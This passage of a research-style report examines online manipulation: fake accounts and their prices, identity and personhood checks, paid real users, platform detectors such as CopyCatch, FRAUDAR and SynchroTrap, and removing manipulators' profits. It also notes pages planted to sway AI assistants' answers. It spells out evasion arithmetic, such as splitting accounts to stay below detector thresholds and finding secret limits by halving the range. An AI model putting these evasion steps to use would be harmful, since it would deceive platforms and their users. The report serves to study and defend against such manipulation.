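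None of the proven limits covers planted web pages. They all rely on ratings or reports from identifiable accounts, and most also require those accounts to have a track record. An AI assistant that finds three pages about an unfamiliar supplement has no such record. A search engine could, in principle, treat each website as an account and give it more influence as its claims prove accurate, but somebody would have to check enough of each site's claims to judge its accuracy.

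## Would one account per person solve the problem?

A strict limit of one account per person would solve only part of the problem. It would stop a manipulator from posing as thousands of people, which would help a lot because most of the guarantees in the previous section weaken as the number of fake accounts grows. But a manipulator could still recruit thousands of real people. Enforcing the limit also requires checking that each account belongs to a different person, and the known ways of doing this let some fakes through, shut some real people out, or both.

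### Telling accounts apart without an authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a large system can't rule out fake accounts unless it relies on a trusted authority. Without one, it can only give each account a task that one participant couldn't do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. An attacker whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can solve 50 puzzles in that time and pass as 50 participants. The system also has to test everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can use one computer to pass the test for any number of accounts, one after another.

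Vouching doesn't solve this. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer whom ten existing members have approved. An attacker who gets ten fake accounts through the puzzle test can use them to approve any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest computer can get many accounts approved. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different account to each group of ten and end up with 100 accounts.

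A system without an authority would therefore need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of everybody, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur proves that attackers can create multiple identities if these conditions aren't met. His view that no large system can meet them is a practical judgement, and it is more convincing for computers, which differ enormously in power, than for people.

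Some systems depend on an authority without appearing to. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified members partly by their network addresses and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A website that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

When people can easily take new names, someone who has behaved badly can start again, so a community has reason to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, recount how a supposed 15-year-old spent months deceiving an online group for parents of premature babies. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

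Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other member loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After every round, newcomers replace a share α of the members.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept "dues", meaning that established members sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round, so the average member stays for ten rounds. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established members in a large community must then cheat the newcomers they meet in about 58% of rounds. This reduces a newcomer's average gain in the first round from 1 point to about 0. That loss is just enough to keep established members honest with one another, because anyone who gained a point by cheating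 would lose it by returning under a new name.

When a member cheats a newcomer, the pair gets 1 point in total instead of 2, so the community loses something too. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. The loss falls hardest on people who leave early, since those who stay win some of it back from later newcomers. Honest raters pay similar dues under the Influence Limiter.

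### What a fake account costs

Many platforms make new accounts slightly expensive to create by texting a code to a phone number. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of the cost of bypassing this check. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receive the code and pass it to the customer. They can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms.

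The researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index uses four of these at a time. According to its *Methodology*, the index weights prices by the number of verifications on offer. For example, 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and 1,000 at $1 would average 19 cents.

In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with a global average of $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, told The Jerusalem Post that verifications for messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet accounts more strictly.

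A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another, largely because platforms can recognise many virtual numbers. If those rates held elsewhere and sellers gave no refunds, 1,000 accounts would cost roughly:

| Country | 1,000 verifications | 1,000 accounts at 90% success | 1,000 accounts at 21% success |
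|---|---|---|---|
| UK | $100 | $111 | $476 |
| United States | $260 | $289 | $1,238 |
| Japan | $4,930 | $5,478 | $23,476 |

These figures leave out the work of running the accounts and replacing banned ones, but the 25 accounts in Lam and Riedl's film experiment would cost only about $2.50 at the British price. A manipulator can also use accounts from cheaper countries when other users can't see where an account was registered. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing its origin.

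Telegram and WhatsApp accounts reveal their country through the phone number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that demand from influence operations caused the increase. The pattern is consistent with that, but prices don't identify buyers, and stricter vetting before elections could also raise prices.

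Governments have begun to act against the trade. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and sellers withdrew Russian numbers that September after Russia banned registrations on behalf of others. But in September 2026, *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reported that Russian and Chinese firms were still offering temporary British numbers. The security company DomainTools reported in *SecuritySnack* (2026) that sites that resell accounts were continuing to expand.

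### Making identities scarce

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging an identity system by how much each identity after a person's first costs. Ideally, the first is free and a person can't buy another at any price.

Stricter phone checks can raise the price, as Japan's numbers show, and a platform could go further by asking for an identity document. The main objection is privacy. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites research on American states that require age checks, where one company serves over 60% of the sites that verify age. That company often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person is visiting. Defenders of document checks hope that accountability will make people behave better, but *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that identifying speakers can make misinformation worse in a polarised environment.

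Deposits and entry fees need no documents, but they are much harder on poor people than on rich ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to wealthy ones. A fee that takes 1 point of benefit from a wealthy member, roughly what cheating gains, takes 100 points from a poor member. Membership is worth only about 10 points in total, so the poor member does not join. A platform could return the deposit to people who behave well, but they would still need the money at the start, and somebody would have to judge their behaviour.

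Vouching through social ties requires few resources. The sybilproof rules described earlier start from trusted people, so they can keep out fake accounts that vouch for one another, but they also exclude real people with no connection to those trusted people.

Personhood credentials, the most ambitious option, prove that the holder is a real person without giving a name. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version in 2001 and explained it with an envelope. Ann writes her new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The issuer checks that she hasn't asked before, then signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet. Ann now has a certified pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. Cryptographic software can do the same with numbers. If a community bans Ann, she can't get a second certified name there, so its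 members no longer need to make newcomers pay dues.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require such systems to limit each person to one credential per issuer and to prevent anyone from linking its uses on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. They also raise serious objections: about 850 million people have no official identification, a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and people who doubt the promise of anonymity may keep quiet.

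Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single institution controls access. But someone with credentials from five issuers may be able to open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. Adler and colleagues accept this because a small limit on accounts per person still prevents anyone from running thousands.

Porcelli's design shows that the EU is close to having such a system, because every member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet. The wallet shows the state's identity record to an issuer, which returns a fixed number of anonymous tokens. Opening a session on a website uses up one token. If a site accepts three issuers that each give out two tokens per period, one person can appear as at most six visitors in that period.

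That limit can't be enforced yet. Under the current wallet rules, a person can delete the pseudonym they use with an issuer, create another and collect more tokens. An issuer that hands out tokens without checking anyone would also break the limit for every site that accepts its tokens. And the tokens don't suit ratings or votes, because a site can't recognise the same person on a later visit. Porcelli describes a future version that would fix this, but it depends on wallet features that don't exist yet. Even that version would exclude people without an EU wallet, and a state could still cut someone off by revoking their identity record.

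### Real people who act together

Identity checks can't stop a manipulator who recruits real people. *Serf and Turf* (2011) uses the term "crowdturfing", a blend of crowdsourcing and astroturfing, for campaigns in which a customer pays ordinary internet users for small tasks such as spreading a message. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) explains that these workers are hard to detect because they use their own accounts, where their normal posts camouflage the paid ones.

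The clearest evidence that verified people can end up under central control comes from Idena, a blockchain project that launched in 2019. It came fairly close to meeting Douceur's conditions by testing people's attention instead of their computers. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates from anecdotal evidence that even an exceptional person could do this for only two or three accounts. Nikulin is a founder of Idena. Bots couldn't pass the test during the period the paper covers, which ended in May 2022.

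Idena members earned cryptocurrency worth $2 to $14 for about half an hour of work. To discourage them from selling their accounts, Idena locked a fifth of their earnings. Withdrawing this money cancelled the account's verified status, so a seller had good reason to take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money. This deterred one-off sales, but "puppeteers" formed continuing relationships with members instead. The members kept solving the puzzles, while the puppeteers held the secret keys to the members' accounts and, at best, paid them for their time.

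By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Idena may be an unusually bad case because it paid people just for having a verified account, whereas an account on a review site earns nothing until somebody wants to influence a rating. Still, Idena shows that verifying that each account belongs to a different person doesn't ensure that those people act independently.

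*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly points out that identity checks restrict who can enter but not how much influence they accumulate afterwards. The checks also work only if people can't resell or share their credentials. Porcelli mentions that the risk of theft might deter renting, since a seller who helps a buyer use a token could let the buyer steal the secret behind it. But a paid worker can write the review personally without handing anything over. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), a study of a paid-task website, notes that a listing may ask workers to use a personal account.

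Other people take part for free. Dan Savage's readers and the fans who added a song to their playlists would all pass an identity check, and so would a company's employees.

### How much the limit raises the price

Hiring a person to open an account costs $12 to $15, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). At the lower price, hiring 1,000 people would cost $12,000, or 120 times as much as 1,000 British phone verifications. The price could rise under a strict limit, since each worker could open only one account.

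Limiting each person to one account protects large targets well, but manipulation stays cheap where there is little data. Matching the 5% share of fake users in Gu's experiment on a service with 100 million users would cost about $60 million and be very hard to keep secret. The small hotel from the start of this report needs only forty ratings, which would cost $480 from hired people and $4 with British phone numbers. An owner with forty willing friends might pay nothing.

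Limiting accounts also does little to stop planted web pages. Porcelli's design would require a verified person behind every participating site, but it wouldn't check whether what that person published was true.

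## How well can platforms detect coordinated manipulation?

Platforms can catch large, repetitive campaigns while wrongly flagging very few accounts. Facebook's security staff checked samples of the accounts one detector had flagged and confirmed at least 99% as malicious. Little is known about how much manipulation such detectors miss. They are also weak against small campaigns, such as forty bought ratings for one hotel.

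### What coordination leaves behind

Fake accounts tend to act at about the same time, on the same targets and from the same few internet addresses. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, suggest that this is because sellers of fake Likes must meet clients' deadlines with a limited number of accounts and machines. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) looks for five such patterns on X: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and reposting an account's posts within ten seconds. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks*, describe a very odd pattern in which three million Twitter accounts each followed exactly 20 accounts from one group.

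A detector can use these traces without judging whether any single account looks fake. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method of linking accounts that share unusual behaviour and then looking for groups of linked accounts.

### Accounts in lockstep

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe a detector that Facebook ran on Likes for Pages, the profiles of businesses and other organisations. It looks for at least n accounts that Liked the same m Pages, where all the Likes for any one Page fall within a short period. The search works roughly like this:

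1. Pick a Like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Collect the accounts that Liked that Page at about the same time.
3. Find other Pages that many of these accounts also Liked close together, until there are m Pages.
4. Keep the accounts that match on nearly all of these Pages, then recalculate the Pages and times from those accounts. Repeat until the group stops changing.

Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues use 20 accounts, five Pages and one week as an illustration. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 clients. Without a detector, he could quickly add 1,000 Likes to each client's Page, or 100,000 in total. If 20 accounts that match on all five Pages trigger the detector, he can use every account for the first four clients but only 19 accounts for each of the rest:

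4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes

He could also split the accounts into 25 groups of 40 and have each group serve four clients. Every client would then get 40 Likes, and no two accounts would match on five Pages. There may be better strategies, because finding the best one is a version of a mathematical problem that has been open since 1951. But with either of these two strategies, he has to buy many more accounts to deliver what he could before.

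The hotel owner's forty ratings would not trigger this detector, because they have only one target in common and the detector requires five. It could catch the seller later if he used the same accounts for other clients.

Facebook had no list of genuine and false Likes to test the detector against, so its investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that the detector caught in February 2013. They found deceit behind all of them, but the sample was so small that the true share of deceitful groups among those caught could be as low as about 87%. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts, while thirteen came from malicious browser extensions that had Liked Pages without their users' consent. Facebook removed some of the flagged users' recent Likes and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month, which means that many of the people it restricted were victims.

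### Dense blocks and camouflage

Imagine a table with a row for each account, a column for each product, and a mark wherever an account has reviewed a product. On a large site this table is almost empty. If a seller uses the same accounts for many clients, those accounts and products form an unusually crowded block. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, give each block a score, which in its simplest form is

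score = reviews inside the block ÷ (accounts + products in the block)

Fifty accounts that all review the same 20 products produce 1,000 reviews, so the block scores 1,000/70, or about 14. A block of 1,000 honest shoppers who write 3,000 reviews of 500 products scores 3,000/1,500, or 2. The algorithm starts with the whole table, removes the account or product that contributes least, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring block from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that no block in the table scores more than twice as high as the one the algorithm returns.

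Manipulators often try to hide by also reviewing popular products. These extra reviews don't help, because they fall outside the block and leave its score at 14. The full version gives less weight to reviews of popular products, so that a crowd of honest buyers around a bestseller doesn't look suspicious. The guarantee still holds because the extra reviews don't change how many reviews the clients' products have. If the weights depended instead on how active each account was, a manipulator could lower the score by posting more harmless reviews.

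The proof also limits how much fraud can remain hidden. In data from TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts serving 100 to 1,000 clients could be sure of staying under the limit only if they posted reviews for fewer than 2% of the possible account-client pairs, which is less than one review per client on average. The calculation assumes that at least half of each client's reviews are fake, and the limit was looser in the Amazon data. The small hotel again escapes detection, because forty accounts that share only one target score 40/41, less than the honest shoppers in the example.

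In one test, Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 clients in a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each account had reviewed about eight clients, the detector's F-measure was above 0.95, with or without camouflage. (The F-measure combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.)

The results on real data were much less clear. In a record of who followed whom on Twitter in 2009, the detector found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of all possible follows to a group of 4,313 accounts. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts were flagged judged 57% of the sampled followers, and 40% of the sampled accounts they followed, to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. They judged the same of 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Some of the remaining flagged accounts may have been fakes with ordinary profiles, but nobody knows how many.

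### Similar accounts

SynchroTrap, the detector that Cao and colleagues built, compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they involve the same target or internet address and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each follow ten people and eight of those follows match, their similarity is

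8 / (10 + 10 − 8) ≈ 0.67

The system links pairs of accounts that score above a threshold and treats each set of linked accounts as a group. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts because almost every account in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged over two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram, in 1,156 campaigns. Security staff reviewed random samples and put its precision at 99.0% for Page Likes, 99.7% for Instagram follows and 100% for three other kinds of action. At those rates, it wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts that month. Cao and colleagues don't report its recall, the share of all coordinated accounts that it caught. Where they could compare, Facebook's existing detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught, so a platform can miss many coordinated accounts without knowing it.

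They also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one target without detection, however many the manipulator owns. With a one-hour matching period and a week of data, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to matter in practice. The practical protection comes from the extra time and machines needed to spread actions out, which make the manipulator's service less attractive to clients with deadlines.

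Search engines can do something similar with queries. *Detecting Promotion Campaigns in Query Auto Completion* (2016) used commercial search logs, which Wang and colleagues identify as Yahoo's. The method links users to the queries they submitted and spreads suspicion along those links. If 30 people search for a known planted phrase, and 25 of them also search for the same obscure backup program, the second query becomes suspicious too. The method then looks for the product that the suspicious queries have in common. Wang and colleagues call it fragile because manipulators can keep changing their internet addresses to look like new users. They note that the study examined only 3,000 terms.

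| Detector | Precision | Recall | Who or what decided the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCatch, Facebook | 22 of 22 groups | Not measured | Facebook's investigators |
| FRAUDAR, Twitter | At least some sign of fraud in 57% of followers | Not measured | Reviewers who read profiles and tweets |
| SynchroTrap, Facebook and Instagram | 99–100% | Not reported | Facebook's security staff |
| Wang's detector, search suggestions | 96.2% | 95.6% | 450 hand-checked examples |
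| Elmas's rule, Turkish trends | 100% | 98.9% | Hand-labelled trends |

Recall, the share of manipulation that a detector catches, is available only where researchers had already labelled both manipulated and genuine activity. For recommenders, *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data.

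### Why rare manipulation is hard to flag

A detector that looks excellent in tests can be wrong most of the time in use, because manipulation is usually rare. Take 100,000 search suggestions, of which 0.48% are manipulated, as Wang and colleagues estimated for Google. Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated suggestions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

- 480 manipulated suggestions × 95% = 456 correct flags
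- 99,520 honest suggestions × 1% ≈ 995 false flags
- 456 / (456 + 995) ≈ 31% precision

To reach 95% precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,100 honest suggestions. Adding a second, independent check with the detector's existing error rates would raise precision to about 98% and lower recall to 90%. But checks are seldom independent in practice, and both could wrongly flag a little-known product with genuine fans.

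This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so much manipulation. A third of Wang's labelled examples were planted, and the reported precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, only about 20% of the suggestions it flagged in ordinary use would be planted. The real false-alarm rate must have been much lower, since the detector flagged less than 0.5% of the 114 million pairs it examined. The 2% estimate rests on about six mistakes among 300 examples, which is too small a sample to predict how a detector will perform on millions.

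### When the crowd is real

A fan club that plays all ten songs of a new album on the night of its release would fit CopyCatch's definition, because the same accounts act on the same items within the same few hours. Protesters who share a link and a hashtag during a march show much the same pattern.

Statistical tests can rule out coincidence, but they can't show that people were following a plan. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) shuffles the links between accounts and items to see how similar two accounts would be by chance. The singer's fans would still be far more similar than chance would predict, because they like the same songs. According to *Setting the clock* (2026), the choice of time limit also determines whether researchers interpret similar behaviour as coordination or coincidence. A ten-second limit might isolate automated accounts, while a one-day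 limit would include many people who had read the same news.

Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires fake accounts to be central to the operation. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that researchers more often measure unusual similarity between accounts, "independent of their authenticity", because this is easier with the data they can get. So a list of coordinated accounts may include many sincere people.

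Researchers reduce the risk of accusing people who had not coordinated by keeping only the strongest similarities between accounts. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), the final groups contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the users who showed any similarity. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) explicitly puts precision above recall for the same reason. It classified 96.4% of the coordinated accounts as contrarian on science, compared with about 29% of the others. If a platform penalised those accounts, nearly all the penalties would fall on one side of a public dispute. That might be justified if the accounts were fake, but similarity alone doesn't show that they are.

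*TeleTwin* (2026) proposes a useful test for this kind of bias, using simulated campaigns on the messaging service Telegram. The test sets each detector to catch 80% of the planted channels, then measures the share of ordinary channels from each political perspective that it wrongly flags.

How much precision a platform needs depends on what it does to the accounts it flags. If it asks them to solve a CAPTCHA, a wrongly flagged user loses only a few seconds, so 31% precision may be acceptable, though it would be far too low for bans. SynchroTrap used CAPTCHAs and cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, so a wrongly flagged user would have kept their other activity.

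A recommender can also give suspicious data less weight instead of deleting it. Mu, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust-GRS*, found that a recommender learns to predict fake users faster than real ones, probably because the fakes resemble one another. They first tried deleting the data it had learned fastest:

| Share of data deleted | Share of the deleted data that was fake |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
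| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 65% |

After heavy deletion of suspected fakes, the system still recommended the manipulator's items, and its recommendations became less accurate for everyone. Reducing the weight of suspected fakes worked much better, keeping the promoted items out of users' top 50 lists in simulations of 12 attacks on three datasets. These were existing attacks, though, and a manipulator who knew about the defence could try to make the fakes less alike.

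### When does imitating honest users weaken an attack?

Imitating honest users weakens an attack when the manipulator has to copy their opinion of the target itself. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists common statistics for spotting fake profiles, including how far an account's ratings depart from each item's average. A fake account can easily match the average on every item except the one it is there to promote.

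The item from the start of this report has 40 honest ratings that average 3.2. Adding 20 fake fives raises the average to 3.8. A manipulator who uses fours to look less extreme needs 120 of them to reach the same average. Fake ratings that average 3.2 don't change the item's average.

A manipulator loses very little by imitating real users on other items, and in a nearest-neighbour recommender this resemblance makes the attack stronger. The resemblance can also be a clue to manipulation. Another statistic that Zhang and colleagues list measures how similar an account is to its closest neighbours, but real people with common tastes also have close neighbours.

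Imitating real users doesn't weaken an attack when the system only counts actions. A fake search for a plumber adds one to the count, just as a real search does. Spreading 301 searches over 301 phones costs more but is just as effective. If most honest hotel guests give five stars, a fake five-star rating doesn't stand out.

### Is it an arms race?

The evidence partly supports the common view that detection is an arms race platforms can't win. After Twitter's large purge in late 2021, the share of fake trends in Turkey fell by two-thirds and then doubled within months. The GEO network that Tang and colleagues studied changed its article formats after bad publicity. The number of accounts that Facebook's SynchroTrap caught on Page Likes and Instagram follows fell after its first month, then levelled off at around 100,000 a week. Manipulators may have given up, or they may have learned to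 evade the detector.

Search results show a similar pattern. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) examined a year of results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised, carry more affiliate links and show signs of lower-quality text. Google's updates noticeably reduced spam, but the effect was usually short-lived. The study is now old, and it measured commercial optimisation, which need not involve coordination.

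*Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) collects other measurements, which concern search results that lead to malware. The security company Websense found malicious links in the top 100 results for 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked from June 2010, up from 13.7% in late 2009. In January 2026, Chinese investigators attributed about 277,800 infected machines over two weeks to a group that had pushed fake software downloads to the top of Bing. These figures show that the problem has lasted, but they can't show whether it has grown because they measure different things.

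Detectors that target something the manipulator needs are harder to evade than the arms-race view suggests. Articles are easy to reword, so a filter that looks for top-ten lists soon becomes useless. But a seller who uses a few dozen accounts to serve hundreds of clients inevitably creates a dense block of links between them, and a paid article has to name the client. To avoid detection, the seller has to buy more accounts or do less for each client. Platforms also sometimes fail to look for manipulation. Many of the accounts in the block that FRAUDAR found on Twitter had openly advertised follower-buying services, and their tweets were still online seven years later.

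### Keeping the rules secret

Facebook has an obvious reason to hide CopyCatch's settings. A seller who knew that 20 accounts and five Pages would trigger it could stop at 19 accounts or four Pages. Without that knowledge, he has to experiment, and he may lose accounts if an experiment fails.

But he may not need many experiments. If the limit is between 1 and 128 Pages, and he can tell each time whether the platform has caught him, he can find it in seven trials by halving the range. Platforms can make this harder by waiting before they act or varying the limit. Sellers who serve many clients learn a lot from ordinary business anyway.

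Secrecy also keeps out people who would help improve detection. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, and it added its random-sample check as part of research that used them. Outsiders can't test Facebook's thresholds in the same way, and a wrongly flagged fan can't easily show that the rule was at fault. FRAUDAR's guarantee holds even if manipulators know both the data and the detector. The best case for secrecy is therefore limited to exact thresholds that a platform can change often.

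### Enforcing rules on AI answers

Google's spam policies have explicitly covered its AI answers since May 2026. This gives Google clear grounds to act against planted pages, but it still has to find them. The detectors described above mostly rely on accounts that act repeatedly, while someone who plants a page may publish only once. A real product launch would also produce the same mix of pages as the most effective attack in Chen's experiments.

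Hacked websites are even harder to detect, because the page has a reputable address and may look different to the search engine than it does to visitors. Rijo describes a case in which a Canadian medical practice's site ranked first on Google for a very specific type of property agreement. First-time visitors who came from Google saw a fake forum with a malicious download, and everyone else saw filler text.

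AI answers are also harder to audit than a ranked list because their sources change more from one run to the next. An investigator who sees a suspicious recommendation may not be able to reproduce it. Google can look for networks of sites that promote the same clients, as Tang and colleagues did from outside the company. That approach works on agencies with hundreds of customers, but it would probably miss a supplement maker who writes three pages about his own product and publishes them a week apart.

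## Can the reward for manipulation be removed?

Removing the reward has worked best where manipulators depended on something scarce that somebody else controlled, such as a bank account. It has worked less well against fake shops and reviews, because manipulators can replace them quickly or profit from them before anyone takes them down. It does little against people who manipulate for reasons other than money.

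### When does manipulation pay?

A manipulator who wants money will go ahead if

gain per day × expected lifetime in days > cost of inputs + (chance of punishment × size of penalty)

The 2017 research on planted search suggestions put their value to the client at about $95 a month and their average lifetime at 34 days. One suggestion would therefore earn about $108. What happens when a platform halves the lifetime or doubles the cost depends on how the client pays:

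| Arrangement | Earnings | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 paid in advance | $108 | $80 | $28 |
| The same, lifetime halved | $54 | $80 | −$26 |
| The same, cost doubled | $108 | $160 | −$52 |
| $1 a day | $108 | $34 | $74 |
| The same, lifetime halved | $54 | $17 | $37 |
| The same, cost doubled | $108 | $68 | $40 |

The client who pays $80 in advance should give up in both cases, but the client who pays $1 a day should carry on, because a shorter campaign also costs less. Faster removal therefore hurts manipulators most when they have to spend money before they earn any. The table leaves out penalties, but a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine would add $100 to the expected cost and make every row unprofitable.

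### Cutting off the payments

Sellers of counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines used to find many of their customers through spam emails and manipulated search results. An "affiliate programme" ran the shop and paid a commission, typically 40% of the sale for medicines, to whoever brought in the customer. The computer scientist Stefan Savage (2013) gives one programme's profit as 16.3% of revenue, so a 20% rise in costs would have wiped it out.

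Most customers paid by card, so each programme needed a bank to process card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why this was a weak point. Some of the same researchers had found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A programme could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks. The old bank might also keep hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue to cover refunds and fines.

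Companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting began to exploit this. They ordered something from a suspicious shop, found out which bank had taken the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 programmes for two years through 429 successful test orders, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

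They then checked where the programme's next payment went:

| Next test order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| Never succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks, and seldom put them out of business straight away. But a programme that changed banks could forfeit over $1 million.

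The complaints did the most damage to programmes selling counterfeit software. One manufacturer complained about every programme and then about each new account they opened. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed, though two had survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about it. Complaints about medicines were less thorough. One affiliate selling them complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but most of those programmes survived.

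Programmes tried to screen out test orders by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents, but this drove away real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes disguised their payments, in one case by running them through a Spanish car rental agency. Disguising payments broke the card networks' rules, so banks often closed the accounts as soon as they found out.

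This approach works only if the manipulation leads to a payment that a bank has reason to refuse. A company that plants pages about its own legal supplement has an ordinary bank account, and no trademark owner will complain.

### Demoting and seizing fake shops

Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods were much harder to deter because their margins were very large. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) describes counterfeit handbags that cost about $20 to make and sold for $250, compared with $2,400 for the originals. From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers tracked Google results for 16 brands. They found 2.7 million manipulated results that led to 7,484 shops, and traced over half of these results to 52 campaigns.

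The researchers estimated shops' sales by placing test orders at intervals and noting how much the order numbers had increased. For one campaign, orders slowed in mid-December, soon after its pages had largely dropped out of the top 100 results. This suggests that demotion can remove the reward, although the researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them. Another campaign continued to receive orders at a steady rate through most of March with almost nothing in the top ten but hundreds of results in the top 100, so moving a result to the second page may not be enough to remove the reward.

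Google also labelled some sites as hacked, but the label appeared on only 2.5% of the manipulated results. One reason was that Google normally labelled a site's home page, while the manipulated result often led to another page on the same site. Where the researchers could measure the delay, pages had been up for 13 to 32 days on average before the label appeared.

Brand owners used the courts to seize almost 40,000 of the shops' web addresses in about two years, but the researchers saw seizures at only 3.9% of the shops in their data. The average seized shop had already been visible for roughly seven to ten weeks. After 187 of the 290 observed seizures, the campaign sent visitors to a new shop, typically within one or two weeks and in one case in less than a day.

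The sellers had a large financial advantage over the brands. At one shop whose traffic records the researchers obtained, one visit in 151 led to an order. At a margin of $230 per handbag, each visit would be worth about $1.50, so a new $10 web address would pay for itself after seven visits. Seizing that address could cost the brand 50 to 100 times what the seller had paid for it. Faster seizures would help, but an address could still be profitable if it lasted only a day.

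### Links that earn nothing

Spammers also post links in blog comments to raise the ranking of the pages they link to. In 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to support a tag called nofollow, which a website can add to links that it doesn't vouch for. In the PageRank formula, a tagged link adds nothing to the score of the page it points to. Blogging software could add the tag to every comment link automatically, so blog owners had almost no extra work to do.

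Comment spam continued despite the nofollow tag, probably because it was so cheap. Suppose a program posts a million comments for $100, and 99% of the blogs use the tag. The spammer still gets 10,000 useful links at a cent each, and some readers will also click on the tagged links. The tag takes credit away from honest links too, such as the sources cited on Wikipedia, which has tagged its outgoing links since 2007. Google has treated the tag as a hint since 2019, so it may now count some tagged links.

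The tag does even less to protect language models, since it affects only the credit a link passes on. The comment's text stays on the page, where a model can still learn from it or an assistant can retrieve it.

### The market for fake reviews

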